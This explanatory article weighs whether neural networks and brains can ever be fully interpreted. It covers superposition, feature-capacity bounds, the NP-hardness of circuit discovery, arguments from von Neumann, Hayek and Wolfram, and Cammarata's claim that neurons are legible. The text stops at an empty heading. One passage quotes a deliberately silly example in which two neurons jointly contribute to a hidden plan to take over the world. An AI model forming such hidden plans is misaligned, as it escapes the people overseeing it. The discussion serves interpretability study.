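# Can neural networks and human brains ever be interpreted in full?

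## What would count as interpreting a network or a brain in full

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers design the training and can look up every weight afterwards, but they almost never know how the weights produce a given ability.

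Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. These two standards are very different, and the difference explains much of the disagreement over whether anyone could ever interpret a network completely. Neuroscientists have faced a version of the same question about the brain for longer.

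### Columns and neurons

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of linear maps. A linear map turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another, in such a way that doubling the input doubles the output and adding two inputs adds their outputs. A matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, specifies the map. Here a matrix with three columns multiplies a vector with three entries:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
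\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}
= 3\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}
$$

A column is one vertical list of numbers in the matrix. The output is always a weighted sum of the columns, and each entry of the input sets the weight of one column.

A chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map, so a network needs non-linear steps between them to compute anything more complex. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, much of the non-linear computation happens in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, replaces any negative numbers in the result with zero using a function called ReLU, and multiplies by the output matrix W₂: F(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).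 Each number ReLU outputs is the activation of one neuron.

Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the rows of W₁ are (1, 1), (3, −1) and (−2, −1). The three neurons receive 3, 1 and −4, and ReLU turns these into 3, 1 and 0. If W₂ is the matrix above, the layer's output is 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 3) + 0 × (1, −1) = (6, 6). The third neuron is off, so its column adds nothing. Each neuron has exactly one column in W₂, a fixed vector that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a reading of this arithmetic that many researchers have since adopted, in which the first matrix holds "keys" that detect patterns in the input and the second holds "values" that the layer adds when it finds those patterns. (That paper writes its values as rows, while *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes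 them as columns.) Many real layers also add a constant vector, called a bias, that belongs to no single neuron.

### The residual stream

The residual stream is the vector that enters and leaves each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. In the example, the stream goes in as (1, 2) and comes out as (1, 2) + (6, 6) = (7, 8). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

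In large models the stream can be tens of thousands of numbers long, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A model with 5,000 dimensions and 50 layers therefore has a million neurons, and the case against full interpretation starts from figures like this. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, so their contributions have to share dimensions.

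A full count includes more than neurons. MLP layers make up about two-thirds of a typical language model for computer code, according to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024). Most of the remainder is in the attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head uses one pair of matrices to score which earlier tokens to draw on and a second pair to determine what it copies from them. These matrices have columns too, but no ReLU acts on the copied numbers one at a time. Mixing the columns of one matrix in the pair and undoing the mixing in the other would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single column in an attention matrix is not a unit in the way a neuron's column is. The embedding matrix adds one column for each token in the vocabulary, so each of these columns already has a label.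 An unembedding matrix turns the last state of the stream into scores for the next token.

Like the attention matrices, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something. Neurons give some reason for that expectation because ReLU acts on each one separately, and for years researchers hoped this would be enough to make individual neurons interpretable.

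### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers hoped to find features in neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a model represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender had its own direction. There is no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them.

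Some neurons match one feature each, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neuroscientists usually call the corresponding finding in nerve cells "mixed selectivity" (*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022). Even the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a nerve cell that became popular shorthand for one cell per concept, responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). The two actresses are associated with each other, so the case is milder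 than cats and cars, but it is evidence against a separate cell for every person.

Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why this happens: a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Three features, red, green and blue, share two neurons, whose activations may here be negative:

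- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−1/2, √3/2), roughly (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), roughly (−0.5, −0.87)

The three vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far from one another as three directions in a plane can be. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of that feature's vector. When red is fully on and the others are off, the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, which gives the exact answer. When red and green are both fully on, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), and the readings after ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is the right pair of features at half strength. When all three are fully on, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as when all three are off. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) also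 produce the same activations, (1/3, 0), so no method could distinguish them using the two neurons alone.

The scheme therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once. It also makes both neurons polysemantic. The first neuron's activation rises for red and falls for green and blue, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find its responses confusing, even though each feature has its own distinct direction.

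Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into a smaller number of dimensions and then recover it. When the features were on most of the time, the networks kept as many as there were dimensions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks kept extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Without the ReLU, the networks did not keep extra features. These networks are very different from a language model, and the researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

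Polysemanticity does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that is either on or off and four features that each predict a different next token. Exactly one feature is present at a time. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. So a method that undoes superposition will not necessarily remove every ambiguity. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

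*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing neurons because they seldom interfere with each other, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But a dangerous property can easily be rare, so a feature that needs a cleaner direction may also be a natural candidate for sharing neurons.

### Four grades of full interpretation

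Interpreting a network or a brain "in full" can mean several things, and an argument that it is impossible in one sense may not rule it out in another. The names below for these senses are not standard terms in either field, though researchers do ask for something like each kind of interpretation.

| Grade | For a model | For a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record: a list of every part | Every weight, and the order of operations | Every nerve cell, every connection and its strength |
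| Complete description: a statement of every part's job | What activates each neuron or feature, and what it does to the output | What each cell or group of cells responds to, and what it contributes |
| Complete mechanism: how the parts interact to produce behaviour | The steps by which the model does each thing it can do | The steps from sensation to thought and action |
| Guarantee: a justified claim about every possible input | "No prompt will make this model do X" | "No experience will make this person do X" |

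The complete record of a model, its weights and the code that runs it, exists from the start. Researchers can repeat any run exactly and change any number inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares these researchers to a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move each atom at will, but adds that this has not brought understanding of the system. No human brain has such a record. Nobody has made a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them, for a whole human brain. A brain also keeps changing while researchers map it, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

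A complete description needs a list of parts to describe, and superposition makes it unclear what those parts should be. Neurons are easy to list but often hard to describe. Features may be easier to describe, but researchers have to find them first. A complete description also needs a standard of accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim of Dmitry Vaintrob's: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Taken literally, this means that even a complete description has a margin of error. As that margin shrinks to zero, the description grows until it is as long as the weights and is only a record of the network. The same holds for a brain, where a statement such as "this cell responds to faces" leaves out how strongly, to which faces and in what circumstances.

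A mechanistic explanation must show how a system's parts work together, as well as describe them. Its unit is the circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and a case that Sharkey and colleagues cite shows why. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. An explanation that the network carries digits, as a person might, would predict every correct answer but would be wrong, because the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish an account of why a model behaved as it did on one example from an account that lets one reason about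 the model in general. Only the second would be a complete mechanistic explanation. Researchers are no further along with brains, since nobody has a mechanistic account of how people produce text, as Sharkey and colleagues remark.

A guarantee differs in kind from the other three grades because it covers every possible prompt. The number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long has about 4,700 digits. A guarantee therefore has to come from an argument about the model's structure, and that argument doesn't require reaching the other grades first. One can prove from the weights that an output never exceeds some bound without knowing what any neuron is for. Conversely, an account of a mechanism worked out on ordinary text may fail on a strange prompt that nobody tested.

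Even in a toy model of superposition, guaranteeing that a readout always works allows fewer active features than guaranteeing that it almost always works. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, a simple readout identifies the active features in nearly all random combinations if the number of active features stays within the order of d/log n. A guarantee for every combination requires that number to stay within the order of √d. With 10,000 neurons and 100,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, the first limit is several hundred active features and the second is one hundred. The corresponding claim for a brain is hard even to state, since nobody can write down the set of possible experiences.

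### Who has to understand

On the strictest reading, one person must understand the whole system. A model with a million neurons would probably fail that standard, but so would an airliner or a large operating system, and engineers do not usually conclude that nobody understands those. They use a looser standard, by which a system is understood if the people who work on it can together explain any part when needed, using their documents and instruments. This is possible because the system can be divided into parts. Elhage and colleagues value decomposition because it allows people to reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

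It is an open conjecture that a community could always succeed, given enough time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its strong form the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a neural network if they have good explanations, memory devices and other tools. They offer no argument that it is true. "Alien concepts" would refute it. These are concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no amount of translation, extra staff or better records could make intelligible to people.

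The understanding might also sit in a machine that can answer questions about the model. This standard is the easiest to meet and the easiest to weaken. A computer that holds only the weights can already answer one question perfectly, which is what the model will output for a given prompt, because it can run the model. Hardly anyone would call that understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, meaning a shorter account from which one can recover or predict the behaviour, but they add that a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. A machine that understood a model would have to give short answers that hold for untried prompts and that people can check. Checking an answer about a model is often straightforward. Researchers switch off or replace the part that the answer names, which they call ablation, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.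 The counterpart in a brain is a lesion, which an experimenter cannot make in a healthy person and then reverse.

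## The case that full interpretation is out of reach

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in his history of the field that for decades the conventional wisdom held that nobody could understand the inside of a neural network. People who still hold some version of that view argue for it in different ways. Some argue from the number of parts in a network, or the number of ways those parts can combine. Others prove theorems about how long a search for a circuit must take, or argue that a system this complex has no explanation simpler than itself.

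### Counting columns

The simplest argument is that interpreting every neuron would take too long. Suppose a model has a million neurons, each with a column of 5,000 numbers, and a researcher can work out what a column does in one hour. This is optimistic, since reading the numbers aloud at one per second would take 83 minutes. A million columns would take a million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Developers usually replace a model within a year or two, and by then the researcher would have covered less than half a percent of the columns.

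The published configurations of three open models give these counts:

| Model | MLP neurons | Working years at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) | 48 layers × 6,400 = 307,200 | 154 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, 2025) | 64 layers × 25,600 = 1,638,400 | 819 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | about 30.6 million | about 15,300 |

DeepSeek-V3 has so many neurons because most of its MLP layers are each split into 257 smaller networks, called experts, and only nine of these are used for any one token. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs, which some researchers call the neuron's poles, can have different functions. Counting poles instead of neurons doubles Qwen3-32B's total to about 3.3 million.

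These numbers are large, but many people can work at once, and AI models can do some of the work. Five hundred people could get through a million columns in a year, which would cost $100 million at $100 an hour. OpenAI used a cheaper method in 2023, when it had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from examples of text on which the neuron was active. Most of the descriptions were poor. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI at the time, had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons. The problem was the accuracy of the descriptions rather than the number of neurons, since GPT-4 attempted all of them.

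Even if people still had to read the results, one person could read descriptions of a million neurons in about eight months of full-time work. This assumes 20 words per neuron, or 20 million words in total, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that a model's size helps with interpreting it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes him comparing interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each answer narrows down the answers around it. Cammarata adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The comparison also points to a risk, since a wrong answer in a crossword constrains its neighbours too. Still, if he is partly right, the time per column should fall as the work goes on, and multiplying a fixed hour by a million gives the wrong total.

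### Pairs and larger groups

Describing each neuron on its own can miss what neurons do together. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The later neuron outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A researcher who switched on each neuron separately would conclude that neither affects the later one.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives a more alarming and deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks. Researchers could describe both neurons correctly and still have no warning of the plan.

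A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2). Studying each pair for an hour would take 250 million working years, so people could not do it even if they divided the work. Computers can do some of it quickly. One neuron's direct influence on another in a later layer depends on how closely the first neuron's column of output weights lines up with the second neuron's input weights. If each column has 5,000 numbers, calculating this for every pair takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one current AI chip can do in a few seconds.

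That calculation leaves out influence that passes through attention or other neurons, and it would not detect the joint effect in the ReLU example. To find joint effects, a researcher has to switch neurons off together and run the model. For a single prompt, a thousand machines each doing a hundred runs a second could test every pair in about two months. Testing every group of three would take them about 53,000 years, and testing larger groups is infeasible.

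Whether this matters depends on how neurons combine. A million chemical compounds also form 500 billion pairs, and chemists have tested almost none of them, but they can predict many reactions because compounds contain a much smaller number of reactive groups that behave in similar ways. If neurons combine according to a modest number of rules, researchers could learn the rules and skip most of the pairs, but this won't work if many combinations are one-offs. Researchers can also concentrate on neurons that are active together on ordinary text, which leaves far fewer combinations to check. That would be enough to explain typical behaviour, but it helps much less with Nanda's case, because the combination researchers most want to find may never occur in ordinary text.

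### How many features a layer can hold

The number of neurons is at least fixed. If superposition is right, a complete description has to cover features, and there may be far more of those. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many could fit into one layer. They use four quantities:

- d is the number of neurons in the layer
- m is the number of features
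- k is the largest number of features that are on at once
- ε is the largest error allowed in reading a feature, whose value lies between −1 and 1

They separate two ideas that researchers often treat as one. In linear representation, the layer's activations are a weighted sum of fixed feature vectors, as in the three-colour example. In linear accessibility, one can recover each feature's value from a weighted sum of the activations. For a layer to have both properties, whichever k features are on, Garg and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

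$$
d = O_\varepsilon\left(k^2 \log m\right)
$$

neurons, and that it must have at least

$$
d = \Omega_\varepsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)
$$

O means "at most a constant times this" and Ω means "at least a constant times this", where the constant depends on ε. The second formula applies when m is large enough compared with k.

The number of neurons needed, d, depends on the logarithm of the number of features, m, so m can grow exponentially with d. The proof relies on the fact that randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions nearly always have small overlaps. Reading a feature picks up an error from every other active feature, equal to that feature's overlap with the direction being read. If k other features are active and each overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total error is less than ε.

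If each feature's direction has entries chosen randomly from +1/√d and −1/√d, a standard probability bound shows that the number of features m in a layer of d neurons can be as large as e^(dε²/4k²), where k is the number of features active at once and ε is the allowed error. With 20,000 neurons, ten active features and an allowed error of one half, m is about 270,000. Doubling the neurons to 40,000 raises it to 72 billion. Doubling the active features to 20 instead lowers it to about 23, far fewer than the 20,000 features the layer could hold with one neuron for each. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends very heavily on how many are active at once, and nobody knows that number for a real language model.

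Spending an hour on each of 72 billion features would take 36 million working years. But 72 billion is the most a layer could hold, and a layer in a trained model may hold far fewer. The weights also have to determine when each feature turns on, and they can store only a limited amount of information. Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion weights, which at 16 bits each store roughly 500 billion bits. If it took 1,000 bits to specify when a feature turns on, and features shared none of that information, the whole model could have at most about 500 million features, which is still hundreds per neuron.

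The features might also be hard to find. Classical results show that about k log(m/k) neurons are enough if the features can be read with non-linear methods, so the requirement grows with k instead of k². A layer could therefore hold features that no linear probe would recover. Sparse autoencoders also rely on linear encoding and decoding, and they already leave part of the activations unexplained. However, the model's next layer is limited in a similar way because it starts with a linear map, and Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function does not significantly increase the number of features that can be read. If a researcher can't read a feature in one step, the next layer probably can't use it in one step either.

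Their results also make it risky to identify a feature by its direction alone. Suppose that "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The two vectors overlap a great deal, but the first activation minus the second gives the exact value of "cat", and the second activation alone gives "happy". The direction a model uses to write a feature can therefore differ from the direction needed to read it, so a catalogue of features may need to list both.

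### The cost of finding circuits

Even with a good list of parts, researchers still have to find which of them produce a given behaviour. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham have analysed how hard this is using computational complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

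In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) begin with the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that, when run alone, gives the same output as the whole network. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the useful question is whether a small one exists. They prove that this question is NP-hard, whether the circuit must match the network on one particular input or on every possible input.

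The proof by Adolfi and colleagues turns a well-known puzzle into a network. Given a party of 100 guests in which 1,000 pairs know each other, the puzzle is to determine whether any ten guests all know one another. The network has four layers, with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair of acquaintances and two more, 1,102 in total. It has a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons or fewer exactly when the party has such a group of ten. A fast, reliable method for finding small circuits could therefore be used to solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. Trying every set of 57 neurons would take about 10⁹⁶ tests. Since the network has only four layers, making models shallow would not remove the difficulty.

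Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend the analysis to most of the things that researchers look for when they study circuits:

| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the behaviour alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
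| A small set that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that produces another input's output when given that input's activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |
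| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but its proposed solutions are quick to check. If a circuit only has to work on one input, for example, checking it means running it on that input and looking at the output. CoNP is the matching class for problems where a "no" answer is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a solution is hard. A circuit that has to work on every possible input could fail on one that nobody has tried.

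Adolfi and colleagues also claim that some of these questions are infeasible to answer even approximately. They prove that no polynomial-time method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, however large that number is. Suppose a method always came within nine neurons. Given a network built from ten linked copies of the same puzzle, it could add extra neurons to at most nine copies, so it would solve at least one copy exactly.

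They also prove that polynomial-time methods cannot get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the smallest circuit size. This theorem does not by itself rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary. Given some further widely held conjectures, no fast method can be right in all but a small number of cases, or right with high probability, and no method can be always right and usually fast.

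All these results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even deciding whether a particular kind of three-neuron network can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, yet developers now train networks with billions of weights. The theorem about methods that are right in all but a small number of cases doesn't rule out that trained networks are easier either, because they are a tiny fraction of all possible networks.

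Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to interpret, but write that the evidence so far is against this. They note that different circuit-finding methods often disagree, and that circuits that match a model on a test set often fail elsewhere. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a similar result for a method called EAP-IG, whose circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. These results are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the problem is intractable, since a network might contain many circuits that do the same job, and a method could pick a different one each time without being wrong.

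Researchers can also look for a less demanding kind of circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal (last row of the table). To find one for a given input, researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour and has at least one neuron that it needs, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, sometimes gives interesting results. They suggest translating NP-complete problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers already exist.

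Formal verification can also provide some guarantees. *Certified Circuits* uses it to certify that a particular circuit stays faithful to the model under small changes to the input. This guarantee covers far less than every possible input, the case where the complexity results are worst.

These results are strong evidence against a fast general method for finding the smallest circuit for any behaviour in any network. They are much weaker evidence against understanding a particular trained network, because an explanation can be useful without being the smallest one. But they show that access to every weight helps less than it appears to. Adolfi and colleagues make this point against researchers who hope to learn about the brain by taking artificial networks apart, and note that experiments on brains face similar barriers.

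### Arguments from principle

John von Neumann raised a more general doubt in a 1948 lecture. He thought that although a triangle is easy to define, it might be very hard to say what the visual system does in general when it recognises that two things look alike. The simplest description might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain itself, and a verbal description could be longer and harder to work with than the wiring. If the same were true of a language model, its weights would already be the best available explanation.

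Most long lists of numbers have no shorter description, because there are too few short descriptions to go round, but a trained network's weights are not a random list. Developers routinely store weights in a quarter of the original number of bits with little loss of performance, and the network trained on modular addition can be described far more briefly with Fourier transforms than by listing its weights. Researchers could refute von Neumann's suggestion for a particular large model by finding a good short account of it, but they could never confirm it in the strict sense. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, beyond a certain length, no given system of axioms is enough to prove that a particular object lacks a shorter exact description.

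Some parts of a model may be compressible and others not. Factual recall probably can't be compressed much, because no general rule gives the birthplaces of a thousand footballers. A complete description of how a model recalls them would include something like a list, which would be tedious but not mysterious. Von Neumann's doubt is more troubling if the only accurate account of something people want explained, such as how a model judges whether an argument is persuasive, consists of millions of small adjustments.

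The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a human brain can never fully explain itself, because it would have to be more complex than itself. He treated explanation as a kind of classification, and claimed that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He allowed that people might explain the principle on which brains work, but not every detail of a particular brain.

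A system can contain a complete description of itself. Some short computer programs print their own code, and von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine that carries its own blueprint. But Hayek was asking for more than a description. A better reply to him is that brains don't work alone. Thousands of people with notebooks and computers can distinguish many more states than one brain can, so his argument doesn't rule out their explaining one brain. It would only rule out the group fully explaining itself. The argument has even less force for language models, because the explainer and the thing explained are different. A brain is also more complex by a crude count, with something like 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, compared with 33 billion weights in Qwen3-32B.

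Remmelt, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related claim about AI systems, that monitoring the effects of any piece of code takes more code than the piece itself. This is not true of every property, since a one-line program can check whether any of a billion weights is negative. His case is stronger for effects in the outside world, which are his main concern. He compares a network's parts to a liver. A school pupil learns that the liver filters toxins, a biology student learns many other functions, and a specialist eventually concludes that nobody could list what a liver does in every context. A neuron's column adds the same vector in every context, so that part of its job can be described completely. But the consequences of adding the vector depend on what else is in the stream, and then on what people do with the model's output, which no study of the weights alone would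 cover.

Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if its outcome can't be predicted much faster than by running it. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Despite this simple rule, nobody has found a way to work out the colour of the middle cell after a million steps that is much faster than running them all. If language models are like this, researchers could know every weight and rule in a model and still be unable to predict its answers much faster than by running it.

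A model's exact words may well be computationally irreducible, meaning that no one can predict them without running the model, but this rules out less interpretation than it seems to. Running a model takes little computation, and a pass for one token has a fixed number of steps, so researchers can follow it from beginning to end. Irreducible systems can also have predictable features. The cells near the left edge of Rule 30 settle into repeating stripes, and someone who understands a strong chess program can predict that it will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. Irreducibility is a more serious problem for guarantees, because a guarantee that a model will never do X requires whether it does X to be one of the predictable features. That is a demanding requirement for a model that writes thousands of tokens and reads each one back before choosing the next.

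Several prominent researchers have expressed doubts without tying them to one of these arguments. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who pioneered much of mechanistic interpretability, as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, said at a Future of Life Institute talk in October 2024 that he did not believe people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they could get some interesting clues. He hoped, however, that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be broken into parts that people can interpret, even if the networks that carry out those parts remain obscure.

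## The case that networks can be read neuron by neuron

Interpretability researchers began by looking for neurons that each stood for one concept and "quickly learned that nothing like that existed", according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that they gave up too early. He helped create the view he now rejects by co-writing *Zoom In* (2020), which presented the two best-known examples of neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things.

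The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and thezvi quotes its argument in four steps:

1. Networks learn by one principle, generalisation, which groups similar things together, so researchers don't have to untangle a network before they study it.
2. Studying neurons directly works much better on modern models, with modern tools, than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as it goes on.
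4. Reading neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata labels this step "highly speculative".

### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata writes that he had seen the images that activated it most strongly hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds considering what they might have in common. He decided that it was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

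A skeptic could reply that any collection of objects has something in common if one looks hard enough. Dean Ball, who is sympathetic to the essay, unintentionally illustrates the problem in *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that the link might be that Italy makes or grows them all. That could be right, but it could also be a story made up to fit the list. One can find out by testing the neuron on things that were not on the list. If it detects Italian products, it should respond to Parmesan but not to a red sports car from Germany.

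The V shape does fairly well on this kind of test, though not perfectly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an early description of the neuron that also lists cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects Vs, because a pure V detector would respond equally to a V in any object.

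The other example from *Zoom In* was a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car signal seems to spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in an unusual combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the field's first example of superposition in a real network was a mistake, although superposition could still occur elsewhere.

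### Retraining the network

Besides rereading old examples, Cammarata ran an experiment. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 was its least legible, with almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with standard architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable.

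This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original network's neurons mix unrelated concepts, because the new network has no more neurons than the old one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, whereas they should have mixed unrelated concepts the most if a shortage of neurons were the cause. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

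It is less clear how far this result applies to language models. The original InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and its last layer before that decision has 1,024 neurons, so almost every category could have its own neuron. A language model has to represent far more than 1,000 concepts. "Easily interpretable" is also the judgement of someone who had a hypothesis to defend. A stronger test would have judges rate neurons from the old and new networks without knowing which network each came from.

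### Recursive generalisation

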